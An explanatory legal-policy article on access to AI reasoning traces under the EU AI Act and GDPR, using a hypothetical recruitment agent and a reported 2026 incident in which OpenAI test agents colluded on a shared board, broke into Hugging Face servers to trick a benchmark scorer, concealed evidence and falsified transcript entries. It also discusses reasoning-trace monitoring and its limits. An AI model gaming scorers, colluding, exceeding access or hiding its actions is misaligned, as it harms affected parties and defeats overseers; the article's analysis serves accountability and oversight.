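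A trace can fall within Article 74 even if it is not part of a log. If the vendor used last year's traces to train a new version of the agent, those traces are training data. If it recorded traces in its tests, they may belong to the technical documentation. Mahale notes that this documentation must also describe how the software components build on each other. That description would show that a database query comes before the scoring call, but not what the query returned for Keller.

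Article 74 also preserves the authorities' powers under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 14 of that law lets them carry out unannounced inspections and demand relevant documents, data and information on a product's compliance, wherever the company stores them. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers, so the authority can also ask the employer. A vendor that keeps reasoning outside its Article 12 log may be free to delete that reasoning sooner, but it probably cannot refuse to show an authority relevant traces it still has.

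If only the model company has readable text, the national authority may need the AI Office's help. An unofficial copy of *Article 75*, with the wording from before the July amendments, provides for this help when an authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information "related to the general-purpose AI model". The AI Office then enforces access and, within 30 days, passes on the information it considers relevant. It is unclear whether one applicant's trace counts as information related to the model or only as information about the agent.

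### Equality bodies and data-protection authorities

The original wording of Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, request any documentation that a company created or maintains under the Act, if they need it for their work. According to an article on Mondaq, the proposal for the July amendments aimed to streamline cooperation between these bodies and market surveillance authorities. An equality body should therefore check whether the amended text requires it to send its request through the market surveillance authority.

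Whether "documentation" includes logs is unclear. Article 26(6) requires banks to keep logs as part of their documentation, which suggests that it does, but Article 21 deals with documentation and logs in separate paragraphs, which suggests that it does not. If the documentation is insufficient, an equality body can avoid this dispute by using Article 77 to ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The testers could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a mention of an MS charity, and read the reasoning the agent generates for each.

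A data-protection authority has the clearest right to the traces. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the personal data and information it needs from a controller or processor. This power already applies, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

### The Commission's powers over model companies

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to ask a model company for its documentation and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission could request traces from an incident such as July's attack on Hugging Face if it needed them to judge whether OpenAI had met its duties. It would rarely have grounds to request Keller's trace, because national authorities supervise the vendor and the employer.

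The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The experts could generate new traces, and this wording suggests that they would not be limited to the summaries that ordinary customers receive. But access to a model does not include access to records of its past use.

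The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq does not mention reasoning traces, although a company that fully answered the questions about monitoring would probably say whether it checks its models' reasoning.

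Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that the requests did not establish a breach. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' accounts of their models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The AI Office has stronger powers over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own model. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, it can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. It can also order the company to retain any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office could use this power to stop OpenAI from deleting traces. The article lists the retention order as an addition to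 a market surveillance authority's powers, so the national authority that supervises the recruitment vendor may not have a similar power.

### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

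Mahale points out that neither part requires the deployer to explain how the system produced its output. The employer could tell Keller that the agent gave her 62 points, that the threshold for an interview was 70, and that a recruiter followed the agent's recommendation. It would not have to give her the trace. But if the employer knew from the trace that the agent had deducted 10 points for a supposed illness, an explanation that mentioned only her career gap would be misleading.

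Mahale argues that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, although the logs that could support an explanation are not due until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the EU did not postpone. Before the amendments, Austria's social affairs ministry had also told consumers, in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), to expect the right on that date.

Article 86 has the same problem as the reporting duties in Chapter IX. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed Article 6(2), the rule in Section 1 of Chapter III that makes Annex III systems high-risk. Mahale mentions the postponement of Section 1 in the introduction but does not discuss its effect on Article 86.

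Article 86 seems to depend on Article 6, even though it refers directly to Annex III, because Article 6 contains the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. If Article 86 applied without that exception, employers would have to explain decisions based on such systems now, but could stop in December 2027. Article 111(2) is another obstacle to applying Article 86 now, because it exempts systems already on the market. These include every Annex III system in use today, unless its design later changes significantly.

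Mahale is therefore right about the dates, but an applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. A court could disagree, because the legislature chose not to change Chapter IX. This problem does not arise for an agent first put on the market in January 2028, since the logging duties and the right to an explanation will both apply from the start.

Even then, Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right will therefore remain secondary to its equivalent in the GDPR.

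### The right of access under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR already gives Keller a better way to see the trace. She can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data and for information such as why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it keeps it. She does not have to give a reason, and the employer normally has one month to reply. Under *Nowak*, the agent's comments about her are probably her personal data, so her request covers the passage about MS whether or not the AI Act required anyone to log it.

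In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. The company may have to provide extracts or whole documents if the person needs them to exercise their rights. An employer that has the full passage could hardly satisfy Keller's request with an entry that reads "health inference: yes".

Keller may also be entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but only if the decision was automated. A recruiter formally made the decision to reject her. In *SCHUFA* (2023), however, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. The same argument could apply if the recruiter just followed the agent's score.

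*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this information must include. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be adequate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

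A raw trace is poorly suited to this purpose. Keller's ten traces come to about 15,000 words, and they may not reflect what determined her score. The employer would do better to have the vendor rerun the agent with one detail changed and tell her what happened. But this explanation would not replace the copy of her data, so the employer would still have to give her the passage.

### Objections to disclosure

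Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A trace may repeat the vendor's scoring instructions, which a competitor could copy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company making this objection must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

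Article 78 of the AI Act already addresses the trade-secret objection to giving authorities access. It requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, secure it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. The vendor can therefore object to a request for more than the authority strictly needs, but it cannot refuse a request merely because the information is a trade secret.

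A related concern is that someone could train a competing model on the traces, which can take little text. In early 2025, researchers used 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model to make an open model called s1 much better at mathematics. Keller's ten traces would hardly help with this, but an authority that requested one day of the agent's log would receive 10,000. The model company therefore has a good argument against publishing large numbers of traces, but a weak one against showing an applicant her own. The argument hardly applies to open-weight models, because anyone can run one and generate as many traces as they like.

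Traces can also create security risks. They may contain passwords or database addresses, which the vendor should remove from any copy. They may also reveal how to manipulate the agent, for instance by showing that a certain phrase in a CV reliably adds points. The vendor could withhold the phrase from Keller while it fixes the fault, but has less reason to withhold it from an authority.

Finally, a trace may contain information about other people. Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, Keller's right to a copy must not adversely affect their rights, so the employer may have to remove another applicant's details. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but normally not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Keller could therefore learn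 when a recruiter opened her file, but probably not the recruiter's name.

### Forms of controlled access

These objections usually affect how a company discloses a trace, and seldom justify withholding all of it.

| Arrangement | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under Article 78 | An authority needs its own copy | It creates another archive that someone could attack, and Article 78 does not restrict what an applicant does with a copy |
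| Redaction with a stated reason | An applicant asks for her own trace | She cannot check the reason without help |
| Inspection on the company's premises | An authority needs to read sensitive text but not keep it | The company may influence what the inspectors find |
| Summaries checked against the originals | There is too much text to disclose or read | The checker needs access to the raw traces |

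A stated reason makes a redaction easier to challenge. If Keller receives a page with a black bar, she cannot tell whether it hides another applicant's name or the agent's guess about her health. If the employer instead writes "name of another applicant removed", she can ask the data-protection authority to check that claim.

Article 78(3) already allows a form of on-site inspection. If a police force is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and officials with security clearance can consult it or obtain a copy. A vendor could offer similar access, but the inspectors should choose the records themselves and have their own search tools.

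Summaries need an independent check because the company could leave out anything embarrassing. Suppose a checker compares 60 randomly chosen summaries with the originals and finds no serious omissions. If 5% of all summaries had serious omissions, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The true rate is therefore probably below 5%, although a sample of this size could miss rarer omissions. An authority could do the check itself or appoint an outside organisation such as METR, which examined OpenAI's records after the attack on Hugging Face.

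### An authority's request to the vendor

Suppose the agent goes on the market in January 2028. In September, the market surveillance authority receives complaints that the agent marks down applicants with career gaps. It asks the vendor under Article 21(2) for all the logs from June to August. The vendor runs an open-weight model and stores every trace for six months, so it still has the reasoning for all 92,000 applications, or about 1.4 billion words.

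The vendor should first stop the scheduled deletion of these records. It could then offer the authority access in two stages. The authority would first receive the event log for all 92,000 applications, with application numbers in place of names, and compare the scores of similar applicants with and without gaps. It would then choose 60 applications and read their reasoning at the vendor's office. The reasoning for those 60 totals 900,000 words, which would take two inspectors about 30 hours each to read. They would take away copies of only the relevant passages.

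Both stages are useful because they provide different kinds of evidence. Janssen distinguishes findings about specific events from statistical properties such as fairness. The scores can show that applicants with gaps do worse on average, while the traces may show that the agent treated a particular applicant's parental leave as unemployment. The authority could reject this arrangement and demand all 1.4 billion words, but under Article 78 it would have to explain why it strictly needed them.

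The vendor might argue that the reasoning is not part of its Article 12 log. It would have a good case on the narrow reading, but the authority could rely on Article 21(1) or its general powers under Regulation 2019/1020. If the vendor had used a hosted model, the authority might find only summaries and encrypted copies of the reasoning. The model company would probably have deleted its readable text from June by then, so the authority would need the company to decrypt the vendor's copies.

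### Keller's request to the employer

The employer rejected Keller on 1 March 2028. On 20 March she asks for her data under the GDPR and for an explanation under Article 86. The employer has until 20 April to answer the GDPR request, and it asks the vendor, as its processor, for everything stored under application 4821. The vendor's software had flagged the passage about MS, so the text is in the restricted store.

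The employer's reply should include:

- her CV, her entry in the applicant database and her score of 62
- the passages in the traces that concern her, including the guess about MS, marked as unverified model output
- the dates on which recruiters opened her file, without their names
- the companies that received her data and the periods for which they keep it
- an explanation of how the agent and the recruiter contributed to the rejection

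The passage tells the agent to deduct 10 points. Without that deduction, Keller would have scored 72, above the interview threshold of 70. Because the trace may not be faithful, the vendor should test whether the line about the charity affects her score by rerunning the agent many times with and without it. If her average score rises from 62 to 71 without the line, the employer should tell her about the difference.

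The vendor may want to hide the exact weights in its scoring instructions. The employer can redact them and state the reason, but it should not redact the guess about MS or the 10-point deduction, because these concern Keller directly. If she challenges a redaction, the employer must show the original text to the data-protection authority or the court.

If the agent ran on a hosted model, the employer might have only a summary that left out the guess. The employer should give her the summary, tell her it is not the original, and ask the model company to decrypt the full text. A model company that acts as a processor must help the employer answer requests like hers as far as possible.

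Keller should also watch the deadline for a discrimination claim, which in Germany would normally fall on about 1 May. A reply from the employer on 20 April would leave her 11 days. But the GDPR lets the employer extend the deadline for its reply by two months if the request is complex, which would move it to 20 June. She should therefore make her claim in time even if she has not yet seen the trace.

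## Using traces to investigate an incident

Keller's request for her data could also be the first sign of a wider fault. Suppose that on 3 April 2028, while gathering her records, the vendor searches its restricted store for similar passages. It finds 40 other applicants whose scores the agent lowered after guessing that they were ill. The vendor now has to find out what went wrong, and the AI Act sets a deadline for telling the authorities.

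### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Marking down applicants for a supposed illness could well be such a breach, because EU law prohibits disability discrimination in recruitment.

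The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline depends on the harm and is counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident.

| Kind of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
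| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The vendor would normally have until 18 April. But if the 41 applicants live in several member states, the incident might count as a widespread infringement, and the deadline would be 5 April. Two days is hardly enough to read the relevant traces, but Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Before informing the authority, the vendor therefore shouldn't rewrite the live agent's scoring instructions to see whether the guesses stop, but it can run that test on a separate copy.

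Article 73 does not mention logs, so it is unclear whether deleting a trace counts as altering the system. But a vendor that kept deleting traces on its normal schedule would be destroying evidence for an investigation the Act requires it to carry out.

The Act doesn't prescribe how to investigate an incident. A sensible order is to preserve the records, collect them, check that they are authentic, reconstruct the sequence of events, read the reasoning, test the explanations it suggests, and report the findings. The best-documented example is the investigation of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

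### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents were given impossible tasks.

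On 8 July, an agent that had concluded in its reasoning that its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that other agents could read. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack that followed. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

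OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR. It attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the company's technical report, which found that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained the highest level of control over at least one machine.

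### Preserving and collecting the records

OpenAI lost some evidence before it knew there was an incident to investigate. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages on an earlier board. The replacement was a reasonable response to the security problem, but METR's team saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured them that nothing critical was missing, but they could not check this independently.

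The recruitment vendor should therefore copy the records before it repairs anything. It should stop deleting any traces that might be relevant, save the versions of the model and instructions that were in use, and ask any outside model company to preserve its copies.

What investigators can conclude depends on how the records were selected. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how agents carried out the attack, but not what share of the agents on the board took part. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. The investigators could then calculate that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack.

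The vendor has the same problem with its 41 flagged passages. In all of them, the agent guessed at an illness and lowered the score. To learn how often this happens, the vendor also needs the traces of applicants whose CVs mentioned a health charity but whose scores did not fall.

### Checking that the records are authentic

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An investigator therefore cannot treat a transcript as proof of what an agent did just because it came from the developer's own logging system. Hashes and signatures would not have exposed the false entries.

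A better check compares the transcripts with a record from a different source. METR's team picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. Hugging Face's account provided another check, since it and the transcripts both showed the agents losing access on 13 July.

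A second record helps only if the agents could not change it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board but cannot rule it out. An earlier copy kept elsewhere would have removed most of that doubt.

The recruitment agent has far less opportunity to interfere with its records, but discrepancies can still arise. If its transcript records a database query as successful but the database never received it, the investigator should find out why before reading any reasoning that relies on the query.

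### Reconstructing the sequence

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, then checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. If a vendor timestamps every step, investigators can avoid this work.

The sequence also has to include what people knew and did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An agent's trace could not show why they decided that, so an investigator would need the alert, the staff's messages and an interview with whoever was on call.

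The way OpenAI discovered its own role also shows why outside records matter. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Each company had part of the sequence, and they connected the parts only when they spoke.

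For the recruitment agent, the sequence of events might begin months before Keller applied. If the vendor changed the agent's instructions in February and the first guess about an applicant's health appeared the next day, the change would be an obvious possible cause. If the guesses began earlier, the vendor would have to look for another cause.

### What the reasoning revealed

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done on its servers. Its forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents had looked for data connected with the benchmark, and OpenAI's early account gave the obvious explanation that they were trying to steal the answers.

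The reasoning pointed to a different main motive. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no valid solution, and they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it accept a false one. METR describes the agents' motives and beliefs, but its evidence is what they wrote and did, which does not depend on whether they have motives in the human sense.

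The traces also provided evidence of what the agents knew. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. METR later found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and unethical. They joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and because they generally tended to help other agents. Investigators cannot tell from a list of server commands whether an agent recognised that it was breaking the rules.

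Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to understand without their reasoning traces. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. Instead they spent days on more elaborate schemes, because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, though OpenAI had set up no such check.

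Those schemes included attempts to conceal evidence, which could easily look like attempts to deceive OpenAI's staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the report, explains that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were usually targeting the scorer. This distinction affects the remedy. A developer worried about stolen answers would secure the answer keys, but that would not stop an agent from trying to trick a scorer over an impossible task.

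The agents discussed the scorer in their messages as well as in their reasoning traces. Messages are outputs, so they would appear in an ordinary log. The investigators might have discovered the main motive from the messages alone, but they would probably have learned less about which agents recognised that the attack was wrong, because the messages were mostly about the work.

### Reading more text than people can read

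Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was only two million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts came to about two billion words, which would take one person some 130,000 hours to read. METR's team instead had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the material and select passages for people to examine. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

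This model was a questionable choice for reading the transcripts, since it was also responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, although they noticed no specific case of it lying.

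Ordinary errors also got through. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so checking their work was a large task. METR still considers the investigation more useful than none, and a manual one would have been impossible in the time available.

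Safety filters can also interfere with using a model to read traces. METR's team had trouble with filters that block cyberattack-related requests until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without those filters. A company that expects to investigate a security incident should make sure in advance that it has a model that will process the evidence.

The vendor's task is much smaller. The 41 applicants' traces come to about 615,000 words, which one person could read in roughly 40 hours. The vendor could use a model to search the rest of the archive, preferably one from a different company than the model that scored the applicants. It should also have people read a random sample of the traces that the search model did not flag, because otherwise they would see only what that model selected.

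### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish

METR and OpenAI agreed at the start on seven questions about topics including the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and whether they had concealed their actions. METR could describe the scope and general terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

OpenAI's main restriction was on publishing reasoning text. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases in the text. In its opening statement, METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is more useful to readers than silent deletion, though outsiders cannot compare the paraphrases with the originals.

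METR also acknowledges that its staff did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers have few other sources of the raw reasoning, because OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of it.

### How far to trust the reasoning

Researchers tested the faithfulness of reasoning traces extensively in 2025. In one experiment, Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether it had mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn rewards by cheating. The models exploited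 the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These results mean that a factor's absence from a trace is weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the charity line affected Keller's score. Suppose also that the model's traces mention 25% of real influences and no false ones. If the trace doesn't mention the charity line, the probability falls only from 50% to about 43%. If the model mentioned 95% of real influences, the probability would fall to about 5%.

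A passage that does mention the charity is more useful because it gives the investigator something to test. OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught about 95% of certain kinds of cheating, while one that checked only its actions caught about 60%. Both companies' findings can be true because a trace may omit a simple hint that the model can use without writing anything down, yet reveal a complicated plan. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that year that a model has a harder time hiding its reasoning when it needs the text to complete the task.

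Another explanation, from the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that developers usually reward a model's final answer without directly supervising its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to leave out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. This advantage can disappear if developers penalise such reasoning too.

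The Hugging Face transcripts are consistent with this account. OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, and METR observed that the agents seemed uninterested in manipulating their chains of thought, even while they discussed other ways to hide their cheating. METR could not confirm that OpenAI's training policy was the reason. The transcripts were also selected from agents whose activity left obvious signs, so we cannot use them to estimate how often reasoning conceals misconduct that nobody notices.

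Industry guidance remained cautious in 2026. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says that reasoning text can show more of how a model reaches its output, but warns that it comes with no guarantee. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that reading the reasoning has proved effective at detecting misbehaviour, but may not remain so if training methods, data or model size change. They propose measuring its effectiveness with three kinds of test. These check whether a monitor can detect the effect of a change in the model's situation, work out how the model reached its answer, or tell whether the output has a particular property.

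OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which already gives grounds for that concern. It also complicates OpenAI's response to the intrusion, which, according to its technical report, is to include more monitoring of chains of thought. Astra's traces may still be useful, but an investigator should not apply the findings about July's agents to a system that runs on Astra.

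The vendor can measure how informative its model's traces are. It could take 200 invented applications, add to each a line that repeated runs show changes the score, and count how many traces mention the line. If 150 do, roughly a quarter of such influences would go unmentioned. The vendor would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

### Testing the explanations

An imperfect trace can still provide a lead, much as an unreliable witness can direct the police to a document. Once the document confirms the account, the police do not need to believe the witness. In Keller's case, the re-runs with and without the charity line would provide that confirmation.

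The trace may also suggest a cause that affected the other applicants. If the vendor's instructions tell the agent to "consider reliability", the vendor could remove those words from a test copy and screen all 41 applications again. If the guesses about illness disappear and the scores rise, the instruction probably contributed to the fault. If the guesses disappear but the scores stay low, the vendor has only removed the evidence and should keep looking for the cause.

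METR's team could do little testing of this kind because they had no access to the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it kept the investigators from checking whether the model would have attacked Hugging Face if, for instance, its task had been possible. Their account of its motives therefore rests mainly on what the agents wrote and did during the incident.

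### Whether any law required these records

No logging law clearly required OpenAI to keep the traces that METR read. Article 12 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because the runs were internal tests and the agents were not high-risk systems on the market. The investigators could read the raw reasoning because OpenAI had stored it for its own purposes.

The duty to document and report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act came closest. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, it is unclear whether the company had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, and the only part that plausibly fits is serious harm to property. That appears to mean physical property, which the attack did not damage.

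The European Commission interprets the duty more broadly. Its guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds this interpretation convincing because the duty exists to inform regulators about systemic risks.

Another difficulty is that the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. LawAI responds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Once Sol's involvement triggered the duty, a useful report would have to cover the internal model too. An incident involving only unreleased models could still go unreported. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with hundreds of packages.

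American state laws leave a similar gap, because a duty to report an incident does not settle which evidence a developer must preserve. Lawfare's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* notes that California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain incidents, and that Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. In California, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm, so the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been reportable there.

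LawAI recommends that California require developers to report cyberattacks by their models, whether or not harm results, and to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. It also recommends giving the state power to demand records and testimony. These changes would make it harder for a company to discard traces after an incident. But they might not have saved the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July, because a duty to preserve evidence has little effect until someone recognises the incident. The law would also need a minimum retention time for ordinary records to cover the period before then.

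### When nobody can read the reasoning

Unreadable reasoning could also weaken accountability after an incident. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that advances in AI capabilities should not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. The article begins with incidents from 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, the RubyGems incident and a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

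In the case of the police tip, the message itself would show that the tip was false, but not why the agent sent it. The agent might have mistaken an invented crime for a real one, mistaken a real police website for part of a test, or known that the crime was invented and the website was real and sent the tip anyway. Each explanation would point to a different fault in the agent or its test environment, and readable reasoning could help to distinguish them.

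Legal responsibility is a separate problem. LawAI sees a plausible argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers break-ins by AI agents, but expects courts to face difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. An agent's reasoning cannot establish what its developer's staff intended, but it may show that warning signs were available to them. If a company's monitoring software flagged reasoning about an attack and the staff ignored the alert, the trace and the alert together would be much stronger evidence than the attack alone.

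The main objection to this argument is that people can often assign responsibility without reading an agent's reasoning. A court could find that OpenAI should have isolated its test agents properly, whatever those agents wrote. Keller could bring a discrimination claim based on how her score changed when the vendor removed one line from her CV. Unreadable reasoning would hinder an investigation most when an agent's actions have several plausible explanations and nobody can rerun the system.

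This is a good reason for a vendor choosing between two models of similar quality to prefer the one with readable reasoning. A vendor that chooses the other model should keep more detailed records of inputs, tool results and randomness, because its investigators will depend more on tests.

### Independent root-cause investigations

METR wants companies to track incidents like the Hugging Face attack systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. In May, METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents from several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

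The proposed investigations would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could provide basic facts sooner.

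The work at OpenAI was one of these narrower investigations, and it fell well short of the access that METR considers necessary.

| Access that METR recommends | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
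| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

The last gap, which may be the most important, is that METR's investigation didn't cover training or OpenAI's planned fixes. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. That could explain why so many agents looked for ways to cheat when their tasks were impossible, but because of this gap, nobody outside the company has confirmed that explanation or shown that the fixes address it. METR also suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would give better evidence than reading traces but be far more expensive.

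Companies have reason to resist such access because training data and raw reasoning are commercially valuable. They could give investigators supervised access on their premises, as OpenAI did, and agree in advance that the investigators may disclose any disagreement about redactions. The investigation would still depend on the company's goodwill if the company could stop or restrict it at any time.

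The recruitment vendor would face the same limit if it used a hosted model. It could establish that a line about a charity lowered Keller's score and that its own instructions made the problem worse. Only the model company could search the training data for the source of the agent's assumptions about illness and attendance. The vendor should therefore arrange help with incident investigations in advance, in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.
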